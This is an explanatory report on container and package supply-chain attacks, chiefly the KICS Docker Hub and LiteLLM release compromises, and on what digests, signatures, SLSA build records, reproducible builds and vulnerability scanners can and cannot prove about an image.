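KICS, a free scanner from the security company Checkmarx, checks the files in which companies describe their cloud systems, such as Terraform files. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks so far* (2026) reports that an attacker logged in to Docker Hub with valid Checkmarx credentials at about 12:35 UTC on 22 April and pushed malicious images. Docker suggests that the credentials came from a compromised code editor extension. KICS had been attacked before. In March, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs listed it among the recent targets of TeamPCP, the group behind the first LiteLLM attack.

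The attacker moved five existing tags to the malicious images and created two new tags. The existing tags included `latest` and `v2.1.20`, so a pipeline that had requested `v2.1.20` for weeks could have received malware that afternoon.

The malicious program still scanned files correctly, so users would have seen nothing unusual. It also encrypted the results and sent them to a server whose name resembled Checkmarx's. KICS reads files that often contain passwords and descriptions of internal networks, so its results are valuable to an attacker.

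Docker noticed within about half an hour, after a new image in a repository it monitors prompted a review. The reviewers looked for a matching release in Checkmarx's source code and found none. They then read the image's build record, which states the source code and build system that produced it. It listed an unfamiliar source repository created only a day before the push. The timing of the push was also unusual for Checkmarx. Docker decided this was enough to quarantine the image repository, and then investigated with Socket and Checkmarx.

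The response was quicker than in the Trivy incident, when Docker learned of the images after Aqua had removed them. Docker has not said when downloads stopped, so the exact exposure window is unclear. It says only a small number of users pulled the malicious images, and it notified them. Docker restored the repository to an image from 3 March, but it warned companies that their own caches might still hold the malicious images.

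Docker's method depended on Checkmarx making its source code and releases public, so the reviewers could compare them with the image. It also depended on Docker watching that repository. A small publisher's image might not get the same attention.

### LiteLLM again, 21 October

After the March attack, LiteLLM moved its releases to a private repository and began signing its images, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which lets PyPI accept uploads from a named build process without a stored password. An engineer had to start each release, and a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it.

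On 21 October this process released malware as version 1.107.0. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give LiteLLM's final account of how it happened:

1. On 27 May, a LiteLLM configuration file went into a public GitHub repository by mistake. It contained the master key to an internal tool that let AI agents propose changes to code. Staff soon removed the file and noted that the exposed keys needed revoking, but nobody revoked the master key.
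2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and took a GitHub token stored there. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. It was also exempt from the extra login check that GitHub requires before sensitive changes.
3. The attacker added code to internal repositories that made LiteLLM's build system send out its secrets. This produced the GitHub tokens of two engineers and keys to several internal systems.
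4. The attacker tried to make the release pipeline fetch LiteLLM's code from a different repository. This change needed an approval that the attacker couldn't get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.
5. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

LiteLLM's approval rule was weaker than usual that week. To ship bug fixes faster, it had allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway. The relaxed rule probably made the attack quieter, but stricter approval alone wouldn't have stopped it. Revoking the key in May would have closed this route.

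LiteLLM first gave a different explanation. It had found an unexpected user account in an internal LiteLLM installation that anyone could reach from the internet, and it suspected that the attacker had taken the tokens from the logs there. Help Net Security and IT-Administrator both reported this explanation. LiteLLM has since said that some of its early beliefs were wrong and that the report by Jensen and Wang replaces them.

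Socket's analysis found the clearest outside evidence in the build record, where the release process had listed its source repository as `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the real `BerriAI/litellm`. A person reading quickly could miss the extra hyphen, but a program that compared the name with the expected one would catch it. LiteLLM's official source code for version 1.107.0 did not contain the malware.

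The malicious release included seven PyPI packages, covering Windows, macOS and Linux. As in March, the malware ran whenever Python started. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) notes that a user who ran Python's package installer to check for the bad version would therefore trigger the malware. It stole credentials, and a second component checked a file on GitHub every hour for the address of more code to run. Socket found that file empty on the day of the attack, and Ankura (2026), a consultancy, reports that GitHub later removed it.

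The malicious packages were on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The container tags `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` pointed to malicious images from 11:46 to 13:51 on GitHub's registry and from 11:46 to 14:20 on Docker Hub.

Several security companies spotted the attack within six minutes of publication, according to TecnoAndroid. LiteLLM's staff found out more than an hour later, shortly before 13:00, or 6 a.m. in California. The Docker images took longest to remove because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to its Docker account. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) appeared at 13:41, and Docker Hub was still serving the malware more than half an hour after that public warning.

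Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). One system can download a package repeatedly, so the number of victims may be lower. Martin writes that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users. The company says enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were not affected.

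### Why the official images were clean in March but not in October

In March, the attacker seems to have had a token for uploading to PyPI and little else. The official image came from a separate build process that didn't install LiteLLM from PyPI, so the malicious packages never entered it. Pinning helped by keeping unexpected new versions of other packages out of the image.

LiteLLM fixed the versions of the software that went into its image, but it let the pipeline download any new version of Trivy. Trivy wasn't part of the finished product, but it ran in the pipeline that held the credentials for publishing that product. A company that pins only the software it ships could make the same mistake.

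Pinning the image's dependencies could not have helped LiteLLM in October. The attacker controlled which source code the release process built, so the process ran its usual steps on the attacker's version of LiteLLM and published the result everywhere. The new security measures worked against users because the images carried a valid LiteLLM signature, which correctly showed that LiteLLM's release process had approved them.

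Trusted Publishers had a similar limit. It protects against someone who steals a PyPI password and uploads a package from another computer, which is close to what happened in March, but it can't detect an attacker who runs the authorised process. LiteLLM had fixed the weakness that the previous attacker used, but the owner's token let the next attacker get around most of the fixes.

In March, users of the official image were therefore safer than those who installed the package, but they had no such advantage in October. Docker Hub users were exposed for longer, because the malicious tags stayed up almost an hour longer than the PyPI packages. Among the distribution channels LiteLLM has reported on, only its private registry avoided the October malware. This supports keeping channels separate, although a private registry filled automatically from the same pipeline would probably have received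 the malware too.

LiteLLM responded in October by locking its public registries and removing all but one member from its GitHub organisation. It said it would revoke every token connected to its internal systems. It replaced its signing key on 23 October, and LiteLLM (2026) later reported that it had stopped using a stored key for signatures.

### What makes an AI gateway worth attacking

A gateway needs a key for each AI provider it uses, and companies often store these keys in the gateway's database so that their applications don't need copies. This is normally good practice because the company can control spending and replace keys in one place, but it also means that a compromised gateway can expose every provider account. A gateway may also hold cloud credentials, since companies often use it to reach models hosted by Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

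Benjamin Read of Wiz told Assured Intelligence (2026) that LiteLLM matters because the most sensitive material builds up there. An inference server such as vLLM usually needs fewer keys because it runs its own model, but its prompts and Hugging Face token are still worth stealing.

Besides the usual cloud keys, the October malware looked for the login files of AI coding tools, including Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. It also tried to extract provider keys and model settings from the databases of LiteLLM gateways. Socket's researchers caution that this shows what the attackers wanted but doesn't prove that they succeeded at any particular company.

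Wiz saw some stolen credentials in use about four and a half hours after the theft. The attacker tested whether Amazon credentials gave access to AI models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies. Thieves with this access can run expensive models at the victim's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. In a few cases, the attacker also listed the users, roles and access keys in the victim's account, which could be preparation for a larger theft.

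The March attackers may not have cared much about AI. They had attacked security scanners shortly before, and Endor Labs' Kiran Raj thinks they picked tools that run close to valuable credentials. LiteLLM is such a tool, whether or not an attacker wants access to models. According to Ankura, investigators have not linked the March group to the October attacker.

Removing the malicious package does not undo the theft. After the October attack, Ilyas Makari of the security company Aikido advised anyone who had installed the bad version to replace their credentials, even if they had since updated. For a gateway, this can mean replacing the keys for every AI provider a company uses and any cloud credentials on the same machine.

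### Who benefits from waiting to update?

In all four attacks, users who downloaded the newest version during the exposure window received the malware. Whether other users did depended on how they had requested the software.

| Attack | Exposure window | Newest version or `latest` | Previous version, by number | Earlier digest or checksum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy, March | 3 days 7 hours, with interruptions | malware | clean | clean |
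| LiteLLM, March (PyPI) | 40 minutes to 3 hours | malware | clean | clean |
| KICS, April (Docker Hub) | end time not published | malware | malware | clean |
| LiteLLM, October | PyPI: 1 hour 44 minutes; Docker Hub: 2 hours 34 minutes | malware | clean | clean |

KICS is the exception in the fourth column because the attacker overwrote the tag of an existing version. Pinning the image by digest would have protected users from that switch. But a user who first recorded the digest during the attack would have pinned the malicious image, so the digest has to come from a version already shown to be safe.

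During the October attack, most LiteLLM downloads were apparently of older versions. Socket puts normal traffic at about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 237,000 in the time the malicious packages were on PyPI. Wiz counted 49,000 downloads of those packages, about a fifth as many. The comparison is rough because traffic varies through the day.

Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* recommends a quarantine period before a pipeline accepts a new release. A four-day delay would have outlasted the Trivy, October and March windows, and almost certainly the KICS window too, given how soon Docker noticed. That delay might not be enough for quieter malware. The malicious KICS image worked normally, and Docker found it by checking where it came from.

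Someone also has to find the malware while the others wait. In March, that happened only after the package crashed on a user's computer. If everyone had waited four days, the discovery might have come four days later. The October attack is more encouraging, because security companies found it almost at once, and they can inspect new packages before anyone installs them.

Waiting to upgrade is risky when the new version fixes a security flaw. In March, LiteLLM told users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it could announce a verified release. That was sensible advice against the malware, but LiteLLM (2026) later disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-42208, in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including the recommended 1.82.6. The flaw let an attacker interfere with database commands through the code that checks a caller's key, which runs before the gateway has decided whether to trust the sender. The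 database may hold the provider keys that the March malware was trying to steal. Version 1.83.7 fixed the flaw.

Users who stayed on 1.82.6 avoided the malicious packages but missed fixes released in 1.83.0. One was for a critical flaw that let an attacker get past the login check, but only on gateways with an optional login method switched on.

Publishing a fix can make it more dangerous to delay updating, because attackers can study the changes to learn how the old version fails. LiteLLM says AI agents make this faster. It has announced a private registry that will give organisations fixes for the most severe flaws before the public release, so that they have time to update. Open-source users will get those fixes only at the public release, when attackers can also start studying them.

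A company can adopt urgent security fixes sooner while keeping its usual delay for other updates. It would need to confirm the fix through a source other than the release notes, since an attacker who controls a publisher's account can label a malicious version an urgent security fix.

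## What do digests, signatures and build records prove about an image?

LiteLLM's malicious October release carried a valid signature, but its build record listed the wrong source repository. Checking the signature alone would not have caught this, but comparing the listed repository with the real one would have.

A digest identifies an image's exact content, a signature identifies who approved that content, and a build record identifies the source code and build system used to build it. Publishers can also sign model weights separately from the image, and independent parties can rebuild an image from its source to check whether the result matches.

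### Pinning an image by its digest

When Docker downloads an image, it hashes each layer and compares the result with the digest in the manifest. If the user asked for a particular digest, Docker also hashes the manifest and rejects it unless it matches. The registry then can't substitute a different image undetected, because the user's own machine calculates the hashes and nobody has found a way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest.

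When a user pulls an image by tag, Docker has nothing to compare the manifest with and accepts whichever one the registry returns. An attacker who replaces the image can supply a manifest that matches the new layers, so the automatic check detects damaged downloads but not replaced images.

Pinning an image by digest proves only that it is the same image somebody recorded earlier, so a digest copied from a lookalike image's web page will reliably fetch the lookalike.

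One image can have more than one digest. A tag often points to an index, a short file that lists a separate image for each type of processor. After the KICS attack, Docker published the digests of three malicious indexes. Seven tags pointed to these indexes, and each index listed one image for Intel-type processors and one for Arm. A company searching its logs for the malware would need to look for all three index digests and all six image digests, because a log may record either kind.

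Pinning also stops updates from arriving. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, reviewed 60 publications on Docker and found contradictory advice. Some recommended pinning base images, while others preferred moving tags because they bring in security fixes. A reasonable compromise is to pin by digest and use a tool that regularly proposes newer digests.

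Immutable tags are a weaker alternative. The registry prevents anyone from moving such a tag once it exists, which would have stopped the KICS attacker from overwriting `v2.1.20`. According to IT-Administrator, LiteLLM had already made its Docker tags immutable before October, but the attacker published a new version number and moved `latest`, which has to be movable. Immutable tags also work only if the registry enforces the rule and nobody with control of the account switches it off.

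### What a signature adds

Publishers traditionally sign an image with a private key and give users the matching public key. They must then protect the private key for years, and users need a way to know that the public key is genuine. LiteLLM published its public key in its GitHub repository, which the October attacker controlled. LiteLLM tells users to fetch the key by commit hash, the fingerprint of one saved state of the repository, because an attacker can't change the content behind that hash.

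Sigstore, an open-source signing project, makes it possible to sign images without storing a private key afterwards. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes how a developer proves their identity with an existing account, such as GitHub or Google, and receives a short-lived certificate. An automated build job can do the same with its own identity. *ARGO-SLSA* (2025) explains what three parts of Sigstore do: Fulcio issues the certificate, Cosign signs the image's digest, and Rekor keeps a public, tamper-resistant log of signatures.

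A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or identity approved a particular digest. Anyone can get a Sigstore certificate, including someone who publishes a lookalike image, so a signature means little unless the user has specified in advance whose to accept. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* recommends giving the exact identity instead of a loose pattern, which might also match another workflow or branch.

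*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a signature also doesn't show which registry delivered an image, because an image uploaded to two registries has the same signature in both. This lets companies that keep their own copies still check the publisher's signature.

Old signatures usually stay valid. An attacker who can move a tag but can't sign could point the tag at an old, signed image with a serious flaw, and the image would pass an ordinary signature check. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) proposes a system in which the site that runs the image also checks how fresh it is.

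Key changes also complicate verification. LiteLLM signed its releases with one stored key until the October attack, with a second from 24 October, and without a stored key from 15 November. It says users should trust the first key only on images published before the malicious release. Cosign doesn't enforce that rule, so a script that still accepts the first key would accept the malware.

### Build records and the SLSA levels

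The most widely used format for build records comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for protecting software builds. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record includes the identity of the build system, the build instructions and settings, and the digests of the dependencies.

SLSA's current levels for builds describe how hard the record is to fake:

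- At level 1, the publisher supplies a record, which may have no signature.
- At level 2, a hosted build service creates the record and signs it.
- At level 3, the service also separates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps, so a malicious instruction in the build can't forge the record.

An attacker can write anything in an unsigned build record. Trail of Bits' *Adding build provenance to Homebrew* (2023) makes this point about a project to bring Homebrew, a widely used software installer for Macs, to level 2. The signed records would let users confirm that a package came from Homebrew's official build system.

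A build record is useful only if the user knows what it should contain. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) lists three ways in SLSA to form that expectation. The user can treat the first release they see as the standard and check later ones for changes, the publisher can announce the correct values, or the project can keep them in its source code. The first method is easy to automate and would have flagged the unfamiliar repositories in the KICS and October LiteLLM attacks. It fails if the first release was malicious and raises a false alarm whenever a project moves.

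A build record doesn't show that the source code is safe. It also doesn't cover what happens to an image after the build, so the user still has to match the record to the digest of the image they received.

### Checking one image from start to finish

Suppose a user wants to run LiteLLM version 1.108.15 from GitHub's registry. LiteLLM signs this release without a stored key. A full check goes like this:

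1. Cosign asks the registry for the manifest behind the tag `v1.108.15`.
2. Cosign computes the manifest's digest. If the user already has a digest from a source they trust, the two should match.
3. Cosign fetches the signature and confirms that it covers this digest. It also checks that Sigstore issued the certificate and that the public log contains the signature.
4. Cosign compares the certificate with the identity the user typed in. For LiteLLM, the identity is the file `release.yml` on the main branch of the repository `BerriAI/project-releaser`, and GitHub's build service must have vouched for it.
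5. The user fetches the signed build record, checks its signature in the same way, and confirms that it applies to the same digest. The source repository should be `BerriAI/litellm`, and the workflow should be LiteLLM's release workflow.
6. The user starts the image by its digest. If they used the tag again, someone could have moved it since the check.

LiteLLM's guide covers the signature check and pinning by digest. The fifth step requires a signed build record. After the March attack, LiteLLM said it planned to add signed build records to its pipeline.

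The fourth and fifth steps name different repositories. `project-releaser` contains the release instructions, and `litellm` contains the program. If an attacker again pointed the release instructions on the main branch at a lookalike repository, the new keyless signature would still have the right identity. The release would pass the fourth step but fail the fifth.

The October attacker could easily have passed even the fifth step. With the owner's stolen token, they could have put the malware in the real `litellm` repository, and the build record would then have been entirely correct. They may have used a lookalike because the malicious code would have been publicly visible in the real repository, where someone might have spotted it sooner.

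### Checks that nobody runs by default

Docker Hub has had a signature system, Docker Content Trust, for about ten years, but Docker (2025) reported that fewer than 0.05% of image downloads from Docker Hub used it. Users had to switch it on, and an ordinary download never contacted the signature service. Docker is retiring the system and plans to shut it down completely on 8 December 2026. It suggests Cosign and a similar tool, Notation, as replacements.

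Sigstore has spread much faster among publishers. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* reports that it recorded 46 million signatures in the 13 months after its public release in 2021. The main package sites for Python, Java and JavaScript have since adopted it. This growth doesn't show how often anyone checks the signatures, and the Docker Content Trust figure suggests that people rarely do if they have to opt in.

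Neither Docker's ordinary download command nor Kubernetes requires a signature from a particular publisher. To require one in Kubernetes, an administrator has to add an admission controller, a program that can refuse a container before Kubernetes starts it. LiteLLM's guide uses one from Sigstore. The administrator installs it, writes a policy with the accepted identity, and labels each namespace (a named section of the system) where the policy should apply. The policy doesn't protect namespaces without the label.

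The policy can also be too loose. LiteLLM's example applies only to images whose names begin with LiteLLM's address on GitHub's registry. If the administrator lists several keys or identities, an image needs to match only one. LiteLLM therefore advises removing its stored key from the policy once every running copy uses a keyless release.

Cloud services differ in which image signatures they can check. According to LiteLLM, Amazon's container services don't verify Cosign signatures when they start an image, so the user has to run the check in the deployment pipeline or in Kubernetes. Google's Binary Authorization can check a signature against a stored public key but can't check LiteLLM's keyless signatures. LiteLLM removed a weakness by giving up the stored key, but some users lost a built-in check.

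### What machine images offer instead

Amazon gives every machine image an identifier that begins with `ami-`. A program that stores this identifier will always get the same image, as it would with a container image's digest. But Amazon assigns the identifier rather than calculating it from the image's content, so users can't recompute it and have to rely on Amazon's catalogue.

Amazon also records which account owns each image, and a publisher can't list someone else's account as the owner. The owner field and the Allowed AMIs setting, the two defences against whoAMI, both depend on this record.

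The check therefore mainly verifies the publisher's account. It works well against strangers, but an attacker who took over that account could release an image with the correct owner. Users of a container image might notice a wrong signature or build record, but a machine image normally comes with neither. AWS publishes the package versions in its images, which users can compare with the installed versions. However, a hostile image can make its own tools report the expected versions.

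### Signing the weights

An image's digest and signature can't cover model weights stored outside the image. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has a specification for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing. The signature covers the hash of each file in a model's folder, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), so changing any signed file makes the signature invalid. Publishers can sign with a plain key, a certificate chain or Sigstore's keyless method.

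NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in NGC, its catalogue of AI software. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* found that users still have to set up signature checking by hand on the system that downloads and serves the model.

A signature may also leave out files that affect how the model behaves. Many models come with a template, a small file that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examines attacks that use templates and says publishers often sign only part of a release, such as the weights or the container image. An attacker can then change a template without invalidating any signature. The attack fails if the publisher signs the weights, code and templates together and the server checks them all when it runs the model.

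Many people also run a quantized copy of a model, whose weights are stored with fewer digits to save memory. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) studies this practice. Quantizing changes the files, so the original publisher's signature no longer matches. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but their signature shows only who made it, so users still have to trust them to have converted the model faithfully.

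A valid signature doesn't show that a model is well behaved, because a publisher can sign a model it trained on poisoned data. Users also need to run the signature check outside the image that serves the model, because a hostile server could falsely report that the check passed.

### Rebuilding an image to check it

Signatures and build records both require trust in the publisher's build system. A reproducible build could remove much of the need for that trust. If several people independently build the image from the same source code and instructions and all get the published digest, a compromised build system is very unlikely to have added anything. This check would have exposed the October malware, because LiteLLM's official source code for version 1.107.0 was clean.

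Unfortunately, container images seldom rebuild exactly. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, took a sample of 2,000 GitHub projects and could build an image from 1,123 of them (56%). He built each of these twice on the same system:

| Result of the two builds | Projects | Share of those that built |
|---|---|---|
| Identical without changes | 30 | 2.7% |
| Identical after standardising timestamps | 209 | 18.6% |
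| Still different | 884 | 78.7% |

This was a lenient test, since independent checkers would use different machines and often build the image months later. Malka and colleagues came closer to those conditions when they took 5,298 image builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023 and tried to repeat them less than two years later. About 72% still built, and none of the new images had the same digest as the original.

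The study also compared the contents of about 1,100 pairs of original and rebuilt images. Only four pairs had identical files throughout. In half of the pairs, more than 34% of the files differed, and only 70 pairs had the same version of every package. Most of the rebuilt images contained different software, so better handling of timestamps wouldn't have been enough to make them identical.

Careful maintenance makes images somewhat easier to rebuild. Malka and colleagues could rebuild 88% of the 121 official Docker images they tried, compared with 72% of the wider sample. These figures count builds that finished, and the results may not have matched the originals. When Solarin rebuilt an official image for the Go programming language, two of its five layers differed from the published ones. The layer with the Go tools, by far the largest, matched exactly. A reviewer could have concentrated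 on the two small layers instead of inspecting the whole image, which is much less work, though even a few changed bytes can be malicious.

Solarin doesn't give a separate rate for GPU images, but GPU images have most of the features that make builds differ. One of his examples is a Dockerfile for llama-cpp-python, a library for running language models, which starts from an NVIDIA CUDA image. It upgrades the operating system's packages to the newest versions available that day and leaves behind package lists and download caches. These files can differ between builds even if the program is the same.

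Compiling adds more differences. Compilers may record the time, the folder they ran in or the order in which parallel jobs finished, and vLLM requires compiling many GPU programs. Python also saves a compiled copy of each package it uses, normally with a timestamp inside. Solarin found differences in compiled files in 20% of the images he inspected, and in files such as generated reports or downloaded models in 13%. A difference in one file is enough to change an image's digest, and a GPU image contains many files.

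An exact rebuild of a GPU image can show that the publisher assembled it honestly, but not what CUDA libraries such as cuBLAS and cuDNN do. NVIDIA doesn't publish their source code, so everyone who rebuilds the image copies the same compiled files from NVIDIA.

### Which check catches which problem?

The table assumes that the user knows who the real publisher is and has the correct identity, repository and source code to compare with.

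| Check | Lookalike image | Overwritten tag | Stolen publisher password | Captured release pipeline | Honest publisher, flawed dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned digest | if the digest came from the real publisher | yes | until the user upgrades | until the user upgrades | no |
| Publisher's signature | yes | yes, unless the replacement is an old signed image | if signing needs a separate credential | no | no |
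| Signed build record | yes | yes, with the same exception | if the password can't start a real build | sometimes | no |
| Signature on the weights | weights only | weights only | weights only | weights only, and only if the pipeline can't sign them | no |
| Reproducible build | yes | yes | yes | if the official source is clean | no |

Signatures catch a lookalike image because its publisher can't sign as the real one, but only if the user knows the real publisher's identity. Someone who believes that a fake account belongs to vLLM may also copy the expected identity from that account's instructions, and then every check will pass.

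A stolen registry password lets an attacker upload images, as in the KICS attack. If the publisher signs images from a separate build system, the attacker can't produce the right signature unless the stolen account also controls that system. Docker says its Hardened Images, which it builds from source and signs itself, make such substitutions much harder. That reasoning is sound for a stolen publisher password, but the signatures would not help if someone took over Docker's build pipeline.

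Pinning protects users from a compromised pipeline only while they stay on an older image. Once they upgrade to the malicious release, they will pin that one. The publisher's signature doesn't help either, because the pipeline creates it. LiteLLM said its pipeline "built, signed and published" the October malware.

A build record may expose a compromised pipeline if the attacker used the wrong source repository, as happened in October, but not if the attacker changed the real source code. An attacker who controls the build instructions may be able to falsify the record, unless the build service fills in the important fields itself, as it does at SLSA level 3. A reproducible build catches any malware that the pipeline added, but not malware already in the official source, because every rebuild will include it.

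Digests, signatures, build records and rebuilds do not detect a flaw in a dependency that an honest publisher included. The signatures are genuine, and a rebuild includes the same flaw. A user who pins a digest keeps getting the flawed image even after the publisher releases a fixed one. A build record can help once someone discovers the flaw, because it lists the digests of the dependencies. The publisher can then search its records for the images that contain the flawed package.

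## How many flaws do images inherit, and can a scan find them?

Even an honest publisher's image usually contains many known vulnerabilities, which are publicly catalogued flaws, most with a CVE number. Many come from the operating system files in the image's base layers, which the publisher took from somebody else. A vulnerability scanner can list these flaws, but two scanners may return very different lists for the same image.

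### How a flaw spreads through layers

Suppose the Ubuntu files in one of NVIDIA's CUDA images include a flawed copy of zlib, a small library that compresses data. If the vLLM maintainers start from that image, their image contains the same layer and its flaw. A user who then adds audio support with a two-line Dockerfile creates a third image with the flaw, though only zlib's developers made a mistake.

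When Ubuntu releases a fixed zlib, existing images keep the old version. NVIDIA has to rebuild its image, then vLLM has to rebuild on top of NVIDIA's, and then the user has to rebuild on top of vLLM's. The user can avoid the wait by upgrading zlib in their own layer. Programs in the container will then find the new copy, although the old one remains in the layer underneath.

Kapelinski and colleagues built a system called ChimangoScan to measure this kind of inheritance on Docker Hub. It works in three stages:

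1. ChimangoScan searched Docker Hub for repository names over several months in 2026. It started with single characters and lengthened any search that hit the site's limit of 10,000 results. This produced the list of 12.7 million repositories.
2. It took 5.6 million of these repositories, the most downloaded first, and recorded the order of the layers in their recent images. It calculated an identifier for each layer from the layer's own digest and the identifier of the layer below. Two images share an identifier only if they match from the bottom up to that layer, so a shared identifier reveals a common base.
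3. It ranked the images by how many downloads depend on them, then scanned the latest image from each of the top 52,895 repositories.

The ranking score adds an image's own downloads to those of the images built on it. Alpine, a very small Linux distribution, has 11.8 billion downloads of its own, and images built on its layers add about 71 billion. Base images are often built on other base images, so ChimangoScan credits each image's downloads only to its most downloaded ancestor. The top 52,895 repositories account for 84.7% of the 663.8 billion downloads that Docker Hub has recorded.

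### How many flaws the most-used images contain

Of the images scanned, 96.3% had at least one known vulnerability, and 93.4% had at least one that a scanner rated critical. The median image had 885 findings. That count overstates the number of separate flaws because ChimangoScan ran three vulnerability scanners on each image and counted a flaw once for each scanner that reported it.

The scanners found a flawed zlib in 84.3% of the images. One zlib flaw, CVE-2026-27171, was in 23,013 of the scanned images that ChimangoScan had also mapped. Another 1.13 million images were built on those. A flaw in part of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, reached slightly more images.

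Kapelinski and colleagues call these totals lower bounds, since they hadn't yet mapped the less popular 56% of repositories. But they counted every image built on an affected one without checking whether its publisher had upgraded the library in a later layer, so the number of images that still contain the flaw could be lower than their total.

More popular images didn't tend to have fewer vulnerabilities. The rank correlation between an image's downloads and its number of distinct vulnerabilities was −0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The result was almost the same when counting the downloads of images built on each image. However, all of these images rank near the top of Docker Hub, so the comparison doesn't show how they differ from rarely used ones.

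The 130 official images in the sample, which belong to a small set that Docker curates, had a median of 455 findings, compared with 886 for community images. Even so, 93.8% of the official images had at least one high or critical flaw, only slightly less than the 95.6% of community images.

Age made a bigger difference than popularity. Images updated within the past year had a median of 414 findings, compared with 1,085 for older ones. Public catalogues of flaws keep growing, so the number of findings for an unchanged image rises over time. ChimangoScan examined only the latest version of each image, so older versions probably contain more flaws than its results suggest.

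### Why scanners disagree

A vulnerability scanner unpacks an image's layers, lists the packages with their versions, looks them up in one or more databases, and reports every flaw whose affected versions include the installed one. It usually does this without running the software.

ChimangoScan used three free scanners, Trivy, Grype and OSV-Scanner. Together they produced 80.7 million distinct findings, each a unique combination of flaw, package and image. Only 2.7% of the findings appeared in the results of all three scanners, while 30.5% appeared in exactly two and 66.8% in just one. Even the scanner with the most findings reported only 66.9% of the combined list.

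Some of this disagreement came from failed scans. Trivy returned an error on about 20% of the images, mostly because many copies of it were competing for the same cache, so no flaw in those images could be found by all three scanners. If findings were spread evenly across the images, leaving out the ones where Trivy failed would raise three-way agreement to only about 3.4%.

Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025), in *Vexed by VEX Tools*, ran seven tools on 48 Docker Hub images. The tools' totals ranged from 191 to 18,680 vulnerabilities. Trivy and Grype were the most similar pair, with 69% of their combined findings reported by both. No finding appeared in all seven reports.

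The strongest factor was the choice of databases. Tools that used similar databases tended to produce similar reports, with a correlation of 0.88. However, seven tools make only 21 pairs, and the researchers compared the databases by name, not content. Databases are therefore a likely cause of the disagreement, but it is unclear how much of it they explain.

Inconsistent identifiers also distort comparisons between scanners. A flaw in Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates, has one identifier in GitHub's database, another in the CVE catalogue and a third in the database of the security company Snyk. A comparison that doesn't link these identifiers counts it as three flaws. When Churakova and colleagues compared only findings with CVE numbers, the overlap between Trivy and Grype rose from 0.69 to 0.76.

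This may also lower ChimangoScan's 2.7%, since it matched findings by vulnerability and package. In the study by Churakova and colleagues, only 52% of OSV-Scanner's findings used CVE numbers, while every other tool used them for at least 93%. Packages can also have several names, so two scanners may list the same flaw under different package names.

Even a single scanner can give different results for the same image. Trivy scanned each image directly and then scanned a component list it had made from that image, and the two sets of findings overlapped by only 55%. For Grype, the overlap was 59%.

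A clean result from a single scanner is therefore weak evidence that an image has no flaws. The images Churakova and colleagues scanned included eight that Docker Hub listed as having no vulnerabilities, and every tool, including Docker's own Docker Scout, found some in that group. Churakova's and Kapelinski's teams both recommend using at least two scanners with different databases. This will find more of the real flaws but also produce more false alarms to sort through.

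### Why a finding doesn't prove that an attack would work

A scanner's finding means that the image contains a package version listed as flawed. For an attack to work, the flawed code must be present, a program must run it, and the attacker must be able to send it the right input. Scanners mostly check only the first condition, and they do so indirectly, by version number.

In *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022), a scanner reported 887 vulnerabilities in an image for serving models with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. Of these, 462 were in one package, `linux-libc-dev`, which contains files that describe the Linux kernel and are used to compile programs. The package doesn't contain a kernel, and a container uses its host's kernel. Flaws in the kernel may be a serious problem for the host, but removing this package from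 the image wouldn't fix them.

Version numbers can also mislead because Linux distributions often repair a flaw in the old version of a package instead of moving to a new version, which might break other software. A scanner that checks the version only against the original project's list will report a flaw that the distribution has already fixed. Scanners that use the distribution's own database can avoid this, which is another reason scanners report different flaws.

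It's hard to say what share of findings are real. Churakova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 34% of 2,505 findings were correct, but it examined copies of Java software that developers had modified or repackaged. Such copies are difficult to identify, so the figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary container images. None of ChimangoScan's 141.7 million vulnerability findings includes proof that an attacker could exploit the flaw.

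A scan that finds no flaws doesn't prove an image is safe. A scanner can only match published flaws, and some flaws remain in software for years before anyone publishes them.

### How much of this applies to AI images?

ChimangoScan covers all kinds of software, and most of its findings are in operating system packages that AI images also contain. There don't seem to be any published academic scans of current vLLM or NIM images. Zhang and colleagues provide the closest evidence, but they studied images from 2020 to 2022, so their work is now mainly useful for showing where the flaws were.

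Researchers ran 15 containers built from TensorFlow, PyTorch and NVIDIA images. Each one trained, tuned or served a model while a modified tool recorded which files the container opened. The tool then removed every other file. The researchers checked that the smaller containers still worked and counted the reported vulnerabilities that remained.

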